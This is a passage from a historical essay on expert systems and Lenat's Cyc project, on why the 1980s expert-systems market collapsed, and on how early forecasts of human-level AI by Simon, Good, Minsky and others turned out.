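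In another of their examples, a program schedules machines in a factory, and someone accidentally drills a hole through the base plate of a milling machine. Most people would see that the machine can still handle large parts but small ones might fall through. The scheduling program can't work this out, because its builders had no reason to describe the base plate in such detail.

They argued that joining hundreds of expert systems would not help much. Each system's builders had simplified time, space and people's beliefs in whatever way suited one job, and these simplifications did not match. To connect the systems, someone would have to supply the everyday knowledge that all of them had left out.

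This led to the breadth hypothesis, that acting intelligently in unexpected situations often also requires the ability to fall back on more general knowledge and to draw analogies with specific knowledge from distant fields. An engineer with an unfamiliar faulty circuit can use general electronics, try switching it off and on, or remember the last few times a car engine failed. The pair admitted that they had less evidence for this than for the knowledge principle. Their best support came from language. A reader needs to know the sizes of boxes and pens to realise that the pen in "the box is in the pen" is an enclosure, unlike the pen in "the ink is in the pen".

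Their third main hypothesis, the empirical inquiry hypothesis, was that intelligence was so poorly understood that researchers should build large programs and let the results surprise them, rather than start from an elegant mathematical theory. This gave them a reason to attempt an enormous knowledge base before anyone could prove it would work.

They proposed to do this in three stages:

- People would enter a large, broad body of knowledge by hand.
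- Once the system knew enough, it would learn faster by reading.
- When it had reached the limits of human knowledge, it would make discoveries through its own research.

Each of the first two stages might take about a decade, and together they would produce a system with "human-level breadth and depth of knowledge". Lenat and Feigenbaum saw "overwhelming" evidence for the knowledge principle, a "moderate basis" for the three stages and only "suggestive evidence" that the programme might be possible before the end of the century. Even that tentative claim looks optimistic by their own figures, because hand entry had begun in 1984 and two stages of ten years each would have ended in about 2004, with the third still to come.

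### The plan for Cyc

The hand entry was for Cyc, a project Lenat had left Stanford to start at MCC. In *CYC* (1995), he described it as "an expert system with a domain that spans all everyday objects and actions", which makes it the clearest attempt to reach generality by writing rules.

Lenat had previously tried to build programs that learned with much less help. AM started with about 100 simple mathematical concepts and a few hundred rules of thumb for finding interesting new ones. It produced hundreds of surprises. A successor, Eurisko, ran for several thousand hours of computer time in half a dozen fields. Both eventually stopped making new discoveries. Lenat came to believe that they had started with too little knowledge to keep learning, and that people would have to give a program a large stock of common sense before it could learn on its own.

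Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) published the original plan in the winter of 1985–86, in an article also called *CYC*. The team worked through encyclopedia articles sentence by sentence, entering both the stated facts and whatever the writer had assumed readers already knew. One pair of test sentences was "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened." Readers take it for granted that Wellington outlived Napoleon and heard about the death. To reach the same conclusions, Cyc needed entries stating that people live for one continuous stretch of time, that they react only to events they know about, and that news of famous people tends to reach their rivals. Asking why anyone would have passed on the news then led the team to enter a hierarchy of human goals.

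Cyc was also meant to use analogies to help people add to its knowledge. If it contained an analogy between fighting an infection and fighting a war, and a rule about using infiltrators to weaken an enemy from within, it could suggest that a person add a similar rule about medicine. It would also fill in part of the new entry by replacing soldiers with bacteria and weapons with drugs.

In their plan, Lenat and colleagues estimated the work from the size of a one-volume desk encyclopedia, which has about 30,000 articles, most of them one paragraph long. At one paragraph per person per day, entering the whole book would take about 150 person-years. In the autumn of 1985 each article still required dozens of new common-sense entries, but they guessed that after a few thousand articles the rate would fall to about one new entry for every ten articles. They allowed roughly a decade for the work.

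In 1987 Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated that it would take about 200 person-years and $50 million to build just under a million "frames", each holding the system's knowledge of one concept. They supported the figure of a million with several rough calculations. One came from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who assumed that people store four new long-term memories an hour from birth to adulthood, which gives about 800,000. The calculations agreed fairly well, but they estimated only how many concepts people have, not how much knowledge a program needs about each one before it can learn by reading.

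Other estimates of the effort were much higher. Haigh says Lenat expected the encyclopedia to take about 2,000 person-years, and Lenat reportedly said in 1986 that the project would need at least 1,000 person-years and probably twice that. The published plans therefore seem to have been at the low end of what Lenat considered possible.

### What happened to Cyc

By 1995, according to Lenat, the team had spent about 100 person-years on Cyc and entered roughly a million assertions by hand, using about 100,000 concepts. The assertions included "You have to be awake to eat" and the observation that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, while half a table is not a table.

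The team had to change the design several times. At first every assertion had a numerical certainty factor, much like the rules in MYCIN. This became unmanageable when dozens of people were making up numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules, so the team switched to treating most assertions as true by default and having the program weigh arguments for and against a conclusion. They also divided the knowledge into contexts, because some assertions are true only in certain circumstances. For example, people can usually see one another's noses, but not in total darkness.

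Lenat wrote that the purpose of this work was to "prime the pump". He expected a million hand-written assertions to be enough for Cyc to begin gathering further knowledge, from the mid-1990s, by understanding language and by machine learning. In 1995 he believed the project was approaching this transition, and he had very high hopes for the following ten years.

The project left MCC at about that time and became a company, Cycorp. In MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years’ Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), Lenat spoke of "the doneness of Cyc" and said that most of what remained to be added concerned specialist fields. But Cyc had not begun to educate itself on the scale he had predicted. Yuxi Liu, who wrote a long history of the project from archival sources, concludes in a passage quoted in *Obituary for Cyc* (Tsai, 2025) that the breakthrough Lenat repeatedly predicted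 "never came". Liu counts about 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years of work and $200 million in spending. *Douglas B. Lenat*, an obituary that a researcher posted to a mailing list, gives similar totals of more than 25 million rules and 2,000 person-years.

Haigh gives far larger figures, writing that Lenat got 400 researchers and more than $500 million from MCC. These are probably totals for the whole consortium, which employed about 400 people, only a few dozen of whom worked on Cyc. Four hundred researchers working for a decade would amount to 4,000 person-years, forty times the 100 that Lenat reported in 1995. Cycorp says the first decade of research cost $100 million. Even that is hard to reconcile with Lenat's figure, since it comes to $1 million per person-year. Liu's totals, at about $100,000 per person-year, are more plausible.

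Cyc did find paying customers. The search engine Lycos used it until 2001 to work out which meaning of a search term a user intended. MIT Technology Review describes work for the Cleveland Clinic, where doctors could type requests such as "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window" and get a list of candidates for a clinical study. Cyc was also supposed to give its reasons for choosing each patient. Lucid, a company set up to sell the technology, was developing tools for banks. In one case, Cyc found possible insider dealing by combining an organisation chart, which showed that two people had once sat next to each other, with a rule that people who sit next to each other know each other.

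This example shows how everyday knowledge could help a specialist program, as the breadth hypothesis predicted. But Lucid's chief executive, Michael Stewart, said that for each new project his staff interviewed experts and read the customer's documents, then added what they learned to Cyc. Knowledge engineers had done much the same for MYCIN and R1, though Cyc had more general knowledge to start from.

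### Lenat's defence

Lenat wrote in 1995 that he had begun Cyc "knowing we had little chance of success, but seeing no alternative but to try". The mailing-list obituary says he knew it might take decades or even centuries. Both accounts sound more cautious than the published plans, which allowed a decade for entering knowledge by hand and gave a date for the start of learning. But he could have thought success unlikely and still estimated when results would come if the project worked.

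He also argued that the alternatives would fail without something like Cyc. In one of his examples, "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", "they" refers to the police, but it refers to the demonstrators if "feared" becomes "advocated". Lenat claimed that statistics about which words occur together could not settle such questions. In 2016 he made a similar point about machine learning, saying that a program that excels at chess or Go is very different from one that can hold long conversations and influence decisions about human life. Today's language models acquire broad knowledge by training on text. They handle such pronouns easily and hold long conversations, so at least this part of his defence has failed.

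Haigh thinks Cyc fell short partly because a single consistent knowledge base proved impossible to develop. This can't be the whole explanation, because Lenat and Feigenbaum had already written in 1987 that consistency across the whole system was unnecessary and probably impossible, and Cyc's separate contexts could contradict each other. A more serious problem for Lenat's theory is that learning didn't accelerate as expected, even after the team reached the critical mass he had specified and later passed it many times over. The breadth hypothesis could still be true, since intelligent behaviour may well require a great deal of general knowledge, even if entering it by hand is a poor way to supply it.

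Researchers outside Cycorp have had trouble judging how well Cyc works. In *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, Marcus calls it "both awesome in its scope, and unwieldy in its implementation", and says its biggest problem from an academic perspective is that it's proprietary. Marcus is sympathetic to the project and spent part of Lenat's last year helping him write down its lessons. In 1995, Lenat himself asked whether Cyc was necessary, and answered that nobody knew and experience would decide. Thirty years later, *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* treats the question as still open.

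### Who expected what

The companies that bought and sold expert systems mostly wanted useful products. McDermott, who built R1, and Shortliffe, who built MYCIN, tested their programs against specialists in one field and said openly what the programs could not do. Feigenbaum promised expert-level performance and told governments that it would bring economic power. None of these claims required general intelligence, and some leading researchers denied that expert systems had it. John McCarthy, who gave AI its name, wrote in 1983 that hardly any of them had the common sense of an ordinary person, and called progress on common sense "the key problem facing artificial intelligence".

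Lenat expected to reach general intelligence by writing down knowledge, and by 1987 Feigenbaum had endorsed the same forecast. They thought this would take a vastly larger system than any expert system then in use, and that the system would eventually have to learn for itself. The common story is therefore a fair description of Cyc but a poor one of R1 or MYCIN. The collapse of the expert systems market showed that many of the products were not worth their cost. Cyc is better evidence about whether hand-written rules can lead to general intelligence, because it outlived that market by decades and still did not learn as Lenat had predicted.

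## Why did expert systems decline?

The market for expert systems crashed in the late 1980s, and most of the companies that had sold the tools shrank, moved into other work or closed. Some of the causes were technical: rules were expensive to collect and update, and the programs failed outside their field and did not improve with use. But the companies also made commercial mistakes that could have ruined a business with better technology, such as tying their products to expensive special hardware. Only the technical causes are evidence about what rule-based programs could achieve.

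### Getting rules out of experts

Knowledge engineers had to get every rule from a person, who often could not supply it. Feigenbaum reported that when he suggested to experts the rules they seemed to be using, they would agree, then add that anyone who had seen enough patients, rocks or chip designs would know the rule wasn't really true. "At this point, knowledge threatens to become ten thousand special cases," he wrote, in a passage quoted by his critics Dreyfus and Dreyfus in *From Socrates to Expert Systems*. R1's special cases had already been a mild form of this problem.

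The builders' own habits made things worse. *First generation expert systems* (1988), a review of methods for drawing out experts' knowledge, found that builders often put too much trust in textbooks and in experts' accounts of how they solved problems. *AI memories*, a retrospective by Software Memories, lists technical reasons for the industry's failure, including the assumption that the rules already existed in experts' heads and the programs' inability to use large amounts of data. A company with a million sales records could not build an expert system from them without someone who could explain them.

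### Keeping the rules up to date

Digital benefited more from expert systems than almost any other company, but even Digital never finished working on them. Turning the R1 prototype into XCON took more than 50 person-years. According to Bobrow and colleagues, about half of the roughly 2,500 rules Digital added along the way corrected or refined what the program already did, and the other half covered new types of computer or new parts of the job, such as laying out cables.

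By 1987 XCON had 6,200 rules, and about half of them changed each year, so Digital's staff were altering roughly 60 a week. Any alteration could have side effects. Because XCON applied the most specific rule that fitted, a new rule with more conditions could be applied to cases that an older rule had handled correctly. Soloway et al. call XCON's performance satisfactory but report that the program was becoming increasingly hard to change. Digital designed a new rule language, RIME, and began rewriting XCON in it. Wright (1993) says the most serious drawback to emerge once XCON was in service was the effort of keeping its rules current, consistent and valid.

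*How the AI Boom Went Bust* reports that Digital had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems by 1989. That figure covers all the company's internal systems, though some popular accounts apply it to XCON alone. The team probably still cost much less than the systems saved. At $100,000 a year per person, it would have cost about $6 million a year, while XCON's savings are usually estimated at $25 million a year. Haigh reports that Digital claimed savings of more than $40 million from XCON and a related system together, which may be why some accounts credit XCON with $40 million.

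Few other companies had a problem big enough to justify such a team. Customers who had bought software to automate expertise had to hire new experts to maintain it, and a shortage of AI specialists had pushed up wages.

### Brittleness and common sense

McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, called expert systems "brittle" because they were hard to extend beyond the uses their designers had in mind and usually did not detect their own limits. His example was MYCIN. If a doctor told it that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably die of cholera long before the course was finished.

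MYCIN could make this mistake because its rules covered bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection and drugs. None could refer to illness or death, so MYCIN could not account for the chance that a patient might die before a drug worked. A doctor would know to treat the diarrhoea as well. MYCIN's high score in the 1979 evaluation is consistent with McCarthy's point, because every case in the evaluation fell within MYCIN's field.

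MYCIN also lacked medical knowledge discovered after it was finished, such as an understanding of the bacteria behind Legionnaires' disease. When a user typed in an unfamiliar organism, the program replied "unrecognized response", which was unhelpful but at least showed the user that something was wrong. The cholera advice was more dangerous because it looked like any other recommendation.

McCarthy asked specialists whether it would be appropriate to sell MYCIN to doctors for use on their own microcomputers. Some thought so, provided somebody kept it up to date. Others said it was far from ready because it could not detect cases beyond its limitations. McCarthy was undecided. In a discussion printed with *Common Sense Reasoning*, the last part of the same lecture, he told an audience member that the physician was supposed to supply the common sense, and that it was unclear whether MYCIN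 needed any of its own. Expert systems were therefore still useful without common sense, but only in jobs where a competent person checked the result.

Adding more rules was not an easy solution. McCarthy pointed out that people use a single everyday fact in many ways. Knowing that colliding objects often make a noise helps a person make, avoid or explain a noise, and predict that a dog will hear an intruder stepping on gravel. A rule in an expert system captured such a fact only as a step in one procedure.

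Everyday conclusions also change as new facts arrive. It makes sense to ask a friend with a car for a lift, but not if the car is at the garage, unless it will be ready in half an hour. In ordinary mathematical logic, adding a fact never cancels a conclusion, so researchers had to develop new kinds of formal reasoning. McCarthy was working on one that let a program assume that nothing was an exception unless stated otherwise. Cyc, with its default assertions and separate contexts, was the largest attempt to put such methods into practice.

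### Programs that did not learn

After a hundred consultations, MYCIN had the same rules as before unless somebody had edited them, whereas a junior doctor who treats a hundred infections gets better at it. McCarthy thought it would be difficult to make MYCIN learn from its cases, because it had no way to compare one patient's infection with another's.

Some programs did learn. Arthur Samuel's draughts program, which he began in the 1940s, adjusted the numerical values it used to choose moves. But some good play depended on recognising a certain kind of strategic situation, and the program couldn't learn to do that by adjusting those values. McCarthy concluded that a program must be able to represent a change in its behaviour before it can learn it, and that simple changes should have simple representations. He called existing ways of changing programs "education by brain surgery". Neural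 networks with several layers offered a way round Samuel's problem, because training can create new intermediate features as well as adjust the weight given to old ones. But back-propagation, a method for training such networks, did not become well known until 1986, when companies had already committed to rules.

### Do experts follow rules?

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley, and his brother Stuart believed that the knowledge engineers were looking for something that did not exist. Dreyfus and Dreyfus published the argument in 1986 and later expanded it. They divided the learning of a skill into five stages:

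- A novice driver follows fixed rules, such as changing to second gear at ten miles an hour.
- An advanced beginner also responds to things that are hard to put into words, such as the sound of a straining engine.
- A competent driver, faced with too many details to consider, chooses a goal and lets it determine which ones matter.
- A proficient driver senses at once that the car is taking a wet bend too fast, but still has to decide what to do about it.
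- An expert simply slows down by the right amount.

In their account, experts have stopped using rules. They recognise a situation as similar to ones they have met before, and the response comes with the recognition. The brothers cite an estimate that a chess master can distinguish about 50,000 types of position. If an interviewer insists on rules, the expert falls back on the ones taught to beginners. A program built from those rules may beat a beginner, because it is fast and forgets nothing, but it will be "at best competent".

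Stuart Dreyfus tested the idea on Julio Kaplan, an international chess master. Kaplan played at five seconds a move while adding up numbers he heard at about one a second. He still more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. This suggests that a strong player can find good moves with very little conscious calculation. But the test involved only one person, and it doesn't rule out that Kaplan's brain was applying rules he was unaware of.

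Feigenbaum wrote that we think hard about each step when we first learn to tie our shoes, but with practice the knowledge is "compiled" and no longer needs our attention. On this view, experts still have the rules but have lost access to them. Dreyfus and Dreyfus compared this to Plato's theory that experts had learned their principles in an earlier life and forgotten them. Whether or not the rules exist, a knowledge engineer cannot get them from an interview if the expert cannot state them.

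A better reply to the brothers' claim that expert systems are never as good as experts is that MYCIN had matched specialists in the blinded evaluation and XCON had outperformed Digital's staff. The brothers could answer that the specialists in the MYCIN study worked from written summaries, without whatever they would have noticed at the bedside, and that configuring a computer is closer to following a manual than to driving. Even so, "never" is too strong. Their argument is more convincing for perception and everyday understanding, where people draw on years of experience that nobody has written down. In *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do* they wrote that common sense "has turned out not to be capturable in terms of rules and features", and Cyc's record gives that claim some support.

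Their account of experts also does not show that a machine can match people only by working as they do. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 by searching huge numbers of positions on special hardware. A program that learned thousands of distinctions from examples, as the brothers say people do, would not need anyone to state the rules.

### Tools that customers could not use

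The commercial problems began with many firms selling general tools and leaving customers to build their own expert systems with them. Some of the best programmers in American universities had written the tools, and ordinary computing departments could not use them without a lot of help. This account comes from *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999), a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) thesis that draws on press archives and more than twenty interviews with people who had been involved in the industry.

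The firms therefore ended up doing consultancy. A software company can sell another copy of a product at almost no extra cost, but a consultancy has to hire more people to grow. Investors had paid for a product business and pressed the firms for more products, while customers needed more consultants.

Many of the tools were also written in Lisp, a programming language popular in AI laboratories but rare in business. An expert system was most useful when it could read a company's existing databases, so programmers had to connect Lisp to the company's other software. Lisp programmers were scarce and expensive. Phillips says that as a result, companies put very few of the expert systems built in the 1980s into use, and that firms that switched early to standard languages did better than those that waited.

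Some firms also sold hardware. Lisp ran slowly on ordinary computers, so two companies that grew out of MIT, Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc., built workstations with processors designed for it. General-purpose machines soon caught up. A History of AI's *Someone Said This Would Happen*, a short popular account, says that Sun's workstations undercut the Lisp machines on price and that Symbolics went bankrupt. Cutter Information Corp.'s *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (1990), a trade newsletter, estimated that Lisp workstations still made up 20% of the hardware used for expert systems, but that customers had bought most of them before 1989. It expected their use to fall steadily, while IBM, Digital and Sun saw expert systems as a promising way to sell conventional computers.

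Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which also came out of research laboratories and reached the market through start-ups at about the same time. Database companies such as Oracle became some of the most successful in the world. Haigh thinks expert systems fared worse because most companies struggled to develop the skills to use the tools well. This problem was partly technical, because somebody with those skills still had to collect and maintain the rules.

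### The loss of military money

The US military had been an important customer as well as a sponsor of research. Phillips says that DARPA's research spending alone accounted for a large share of the AI market, and that firms with close ties to the leading university laboratories had relied on government contracts. When DARPA began cutting that spending in the late 1980s, these firms had trouble switching to corporate customers.

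Speech recognition had gone well under DARPA's Strategic Computing programme, but other projects disappointed, and the government was cutting budgets generally. At the end of 1987 DARPA abandoned its self-driving vehicle. Haigh quotes two historians of the programme, who write that DARPA's leaders chose "to sweep Strategic Computing under the carpet" and moved computing research towards high-performance numerical work. Some of Carnegie Mellon's vehicle research later proved useful, but too late to help companies that needed contracts in 1988.

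### The warning of 1984

In 1984, Drew McDermott described a worst case to a conference panel that resembles these events closely enough that people often cite it as a prophecy. He even imagined everyone hurriedly renaming their research to avoid the term AI. But in the transcript, *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), he said that neither this scenario "nor even a milder version of it" was likely. He described it so that researchers would take steps to prevent it.

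Roger Schank of Yale came closer to making a forecast. He said large companies were setting up AI groups without enough trained people to fill them, so the staff included many people whose only training was reading a book about AI. He expected that when the groups produced less than promised, company presidents would complain to senior Defense Department officials, who could cut off research money. He also worried that so many researchers were leaving to build products that few remained to work on the hard scientific problems.

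Others on the panel were more optimistic. Ron Ohlander of DARPA expected some companies to fail but thought government funding would continue and probably grow. John McDermott, who had built R1, doubted that disappointed customers would turn against AI. He thought they would learn what the programs could and could not do, and carry on. When an audience member asked for examples of successful systems other than R1, McDermott named several but admitted he did not know how much the companies used them or what the systems saved.

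### The forecast for 1990

In 1985 the AI industry expected rapid growth. *Knowledge Science and Technology* (Gaines, 2000) reprints a market projection from that year, with figures in millions of dollars.

| Market | 1985 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Computers for AI | 364 | 1,570 |
| Visual recognition | 168 | 840 |
| Expert systems | 74 | 810 |
| Natural language | 59 | 650 |
| Voice recognition | 33 | 270 |
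| AI programming languages | 21 | 105 |
| Total | 719 | 4,245 |

The total market was projected to grow almost sixfold in five years. Expert systems made up less than a fifth of the market projected for 1990, and special computers more than a third, so the projection depended heavily on sales of the kind of hardware that Sun was about to undercut.

The real market was far smaller than projected, though nobody measured it well. Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, says that a predicted $4 billion market turned out to be an order of magnitude smaller, which would make it about $400 million. Phillips averaged figures from several publications, warning that they disagreed widely, and her chart shows industry revenue of at most about $1.2 billion in any year from 1983 to 1990. The projection was therefore too high by a factor of roughly 3.5 to 10.

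Cutter estimated that US sales of expert-system tools in 1989 were about $30 million for mid-sized tools and $22 million for mainframe tools. The 1985 projection for expert systems that year was $570 million, though it may have included services as well as tools. Even Cutter's year-ahead forecasts were too high. It predicted sales of 7,000 mid-sized tools in 1989, but vendors sold about 4,500.

Haigh estimates that the AI winter that followed lasted roughly two decades. By 2010 books mentioned artificial intelligence less than a third as often as at the peak, and expert systems had disappeared from discussion even faster. No AI researcher won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, between 1995 and 2010. Grosz (2005), in *Whither AI*, recalls that in 1993–95 the field's scientific society was still worried about a winter and trying to set out realistic goals. The decline may have been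 mainly British and American, since AI publications and funding rose steadily in South Korea in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

### What happened to the programs

Customers can keep using the expert systems they built after the company that sold them the tools fails. Gill studied what had become of the first wave of commercial systems. Starting from a 1987 catalogue of applications, he located an important subset through a telephone survey and gathered detailed information about each. By 1992, most had fallen into disuse or their owners had abandoned them, while about a third continued to thrive.

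Gill's most surprising finding was that the short-lived systems had generally met their technical and economic goals. They fell out of use mainly because users did not accept them, their developers left, companies could not manage the change from building them to maintaining them, or priorities shifted. Gill calls these managerial issues, and they are evidence against the idea that the programs simply did not work.

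The managerial causes were partly connected to the technical ones. A company can often keep running an ordinary program for years after its author leaves, but if it loses the only person who understands several hundred rules about a changing product line, the system's advice starts to go out of date at once. Expert systems that needed constant editing were unusually vulnerable to staff leaving and budgets moving elsewhere, so the maintenance problem probably contributed to some of the managerial failures Gill identified.

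Eom's *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* is much more positive. Eom searched publications and found records of 440 expert systems in use in business. Many had cut the time for a task from days to hours, minutes or even seconds, and Eom concluded that expert systems had become "indispensable tools for effective management". Ninety-seven per cent of the papers had appeared since 1986, so companies were still reporting new successes after the tool vendors had begun to fail.

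The two surveys measured different things, so they don't contradict each other. Gill followed a group of systems over time, including those that fell out of use. Eom counted systems described in published articles, and people seldom write articles about programs their company has dropped. Eom's count shows that hundreds of expert systems did useful work, but it can't show how many lasted or what proportion of all projects they represented, so Gill's survey is the better guide to a typical system's chances of lasting.

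Other evidence on how widely companies used expert systems is mixed. Cutter estimated at the start of 1990 that several hundred larger systems and several thousand smaller ones were working in the United States, and said that companies using them had grown steadily more confident. This partly supports John McDermott's view of how customers would react, although Cutter got much of its information from vendors. *The use of expert systems in business transformation* reports a survey in which British organisations used the technology very little, and often only for routine work.

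### Rule engines without the name

Some of the technology survived under other names. Gaines credits the British AI pioneer Donald Michie with observing that people think a problem requires artificial intelligence only until someone solves it. Once they understand the solution, they treat it as ordinary computing. Gaines calls this the Michie effect and compares it to a magic trick that loses its magic once it is explained. Phillips took the title of her thesis from the same idea, which was a common joke in the industry.

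Rule engines are his main example. By 2000 large companies often kept their "business rules" in a separate layer of software, between the screens staff used and the databases behind them. A manager could change a rule in this layer, such as which customers qualify for a discount, without asking a programmer to rewrite the whole system. Neuron Data, which had sold a well-known expert-system tool, became Blaze Software and supplied the same modelling tools for business rules. The separation of rules from the code that applies them came directly from programs such as MYCIN.

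But business rules usually do a more modest job than expert systems did. Managers can write down a discount policy because they decided it, while a specialist's judgement about a sick patient is much harder to put into words. Gaines cites a developer of business-rule software who stresses that business rules are not expert systems. The inference engine became part of ordinary software more readily than the attempt to capture expertise did.

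That attempt did continue in places. The drug company Eli Lilly built an expert system to monitor its fermentation tanks, based on the knowledge of an employee named Phil, and colleagues called it "Phil in a box". Within a few weeks, Phil was satisfied that it drew the same conclusions he did from the same data. It saved him 40 hours a month and paged him or an assistant when it found a problem or was unsure. Phil retired in 1993, and a trade magazine was still reporting on the system in 2000.

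Gaines considers the Michie effect a sign of achievement. He co-founded the main series of workshops on knowledge acquisition, so he was not a neutral observer, but the examples do show that expert systems succeeded as useful software. They still failed as an industry, and they failed as a general way to automate expertise, because most professions do not have rules that are both easy to state and cheap to maintain. Where a job did have such rules, or was valuable enough to justify constant revision, the programs worked well and sometimes lasted for decades. But even XCON at its most profitable, like the systems that companies abandoned, improved only as fast as people could write and correct its rules.

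## How have past claims about the arrival of AI turned out?

Researchers outside the expert-systems programme have been predicting when AI will arrive since the 1950s. The best-known early forecasts of general machine intelligence all missed, some by decades. Sceptics often claimed that computers would never do a particular task, or would not do it for a century, and then a computer did it. Forecasters who put probabilities on specific AI milestones in 2022 mostly expected them later than they came.

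### The forecasts of 1957 to 1970

On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, told a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh that there were "now in the world machines that think, that learn, and that create". He had some evidence for this, as one program found proofs of theorems, another had learned to tell two printed characters apart, and a manufacturer's computer was designing small electric motors. Simon had written the speech with Allen Newell, and they published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958).

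He then made four predictions for the next ten years, which Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (2020) reprints. They come first in the table below. Muehlhauser traced the other claims, most of them to their original sources.

| Who and when | Claim | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1957 | A computer "will be the world's chess champion", unless the rules bar it | 1967 | Missed. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997. |
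| Simon, 1957 | A computer "will discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem" | 1967 | Missed. A program proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra, in 1996, and AI proved the Riemann hypothesis in 2026, though people had posed both problems. |
| Simon, 1957 | A computer will write music that critics accept "as possessing considerable aesthetic value" | 1967 | Missed. Simon did not say which critics, so any later date is arguable. |
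| Simon, 1957 | "most theories in psychology will take the form of computer programs", or of statements about programs | 1967 | Missed |
| I. J. Good, 1959 | A "really useful artificial brain" in "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2" | 1972–1989 | Missed |
| Simon, 1960 | Machines "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do" | 1980 | Missed |
| Marvin Minsky, 1961 | "Within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence" | Minsky died in 2016 | Had not happened by then, but he said only "may" |
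| Good, 1962 | Machines that can tackle the hardest problems of science by 1978 | 1978 | Missed |
| Good, 1965 | An "ultraintelligent machine" is "more probable than not" this century | 2000 | Missed |
| Minsky, 1967 | Within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" | About 1992–1997 | Missed |
| Good, 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine "c. 1994 ± 10" | 1984–2004 | Missed |
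| Attributed to Minsky, 1970 (he denied it) | "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years | 1973–1978 | Missed, if he said it |

Simon's prediction that psychological theories would be written as computer programs depended on psychologists as much as on computers. *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, by Gigerenzer and Goldstein, explains that psychologists were slow to accept the computer as a model of the mind because few of them had one they could use themselves, and the machines were frustrating to use. At Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies in 1965–66, debugging and maintenance took 56 of the 83 hours a week that the computer was in use. The idea that thinking is a kind of computation spread only after personal computers reached psychology laboratories in the late 1970s. Psychologists could accept that idea without writing their theories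 as programs, so its spread fell short of what Simon had predicted.

In *Letter to the Editor—On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell*, the mathematician Richard Bellman called it irresponsible to say that machines think, learn and create without explaining the terms. He also jokingly advised anyone who hoped to be honoured as a prophet in their own time, "Never make negative predictions." Simon and Newell answered that by "think", "learn" and "create" they meant exactly what the words mean when applied to people.

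Muehlhauser says Simon's 1960 remark about "any work that a man can do" is less clear than it looks because Simon went on to say that people would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment and face-to-face service. But in economics, people can have a comparative advantage even if machines are better at every job, because it can still make economic sense to give people the jobs where the machines' advantage is smallest. Simon could therefore expect people to keep working and still believe that machines would be able to do every job.

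Other passages from 1960 support the literal reading. Haigh's Communications of the ACM column, *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, quotes Simon as expecting, in "much less than 25 years", the technical means to replace people in "any and all human functions in organizations". Simon was wrong about what machines would be able to do by then, though the context shows that he was not predicting mass unemployment. He thought more people would become "mahouts and wheelbarrow pushers" (a mahout drives an elephant).

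Good, a mathematician and cryptologist, gave more dates than anyone else in the table. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". In 1962 he argued that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought that anyone who managed that could probably build one with the mind of a baby, at many times the expense, and then educate it until it could design better machines. He guessed that this would cost about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. Between 1959 and 1970 his central date moved from 1979 to 1994, which lengthened the predicted wait from 20 years to 24.

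The remark attributed to Minsky in 1970 comes from a Life magazine article by the journalist Brad Darrach. Minsky denied it at the time in a long rebuttal, and in an interview published in 1997 he called it "made up". Darrach was careless. He misspelled the name of the robot he was writing about, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and credited the robot with abilities it did not have. A researcher who had spent time with Darrach for the article said that many of its quotations were imaginary or out of context. Minsky may still have said something similar, but the sentence he wrote himself in 1967 is much safer evidence of his views.

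Other prominent people expected slower progress. In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider foresaw a period in which people and computers would work as partners before machines could do much thinking alone. He suggested it might last 15 years, but added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500". When Minsky offered at a 1961 panel to bet that an IBM 704 could read printed letters faster than a person, given the right program, John Pierce of Bell Laboratories asked, "How long do we have to wait?"

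Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, made the most accurate predictions. In 1961 he suggested that recognising patterns and translating languages might need a new type of machine whose components worked in groups, with no single component having an easily described job. This fairly describes the neural networks that do both today, though they run on conventional computers. In 1963, when simulated neural networks had a few thousand neurons at most, he called them an important line of research with a long-range future, but did not expect spectacular results for a decade or two.

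### What 67 researchers thought in 1972

Famous quotations are a poor guide to what a whole field believes. In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, Michie (1973) reported a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. Of these, 27% expected a computer to show adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later.

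The first group had been proved wrong by 1992. The second group's deadline passed in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, which still fell well short of an adult's abilities in many respects. The largest group was right that it would take more than 50 years.

The poll has weaknesses. Michie presented the results in a graph, but *Michie Survey* by AI Impacts points out that he wrote little about the method, so it is unclear whether he ran the poll himself. The form also seems to have offered no option between 20 and 50 years, so some of the middle group may have had an earlier date in mind. Nobody seems to have asked the respondents how confident they were.

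Still, the people polled were more cautious than those who made public forecasts. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* compares the poll with a collection of published statements. All six statements from before 1980 predicted AI in less than 30 years. More generally, AI Impacts finds that predictions from surveys are roughly a decade later than those people volunteer. This makes sense, since people who don't expect AI for 60 years have little reason to announce it.

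### The Lighthill report and the first AI winter

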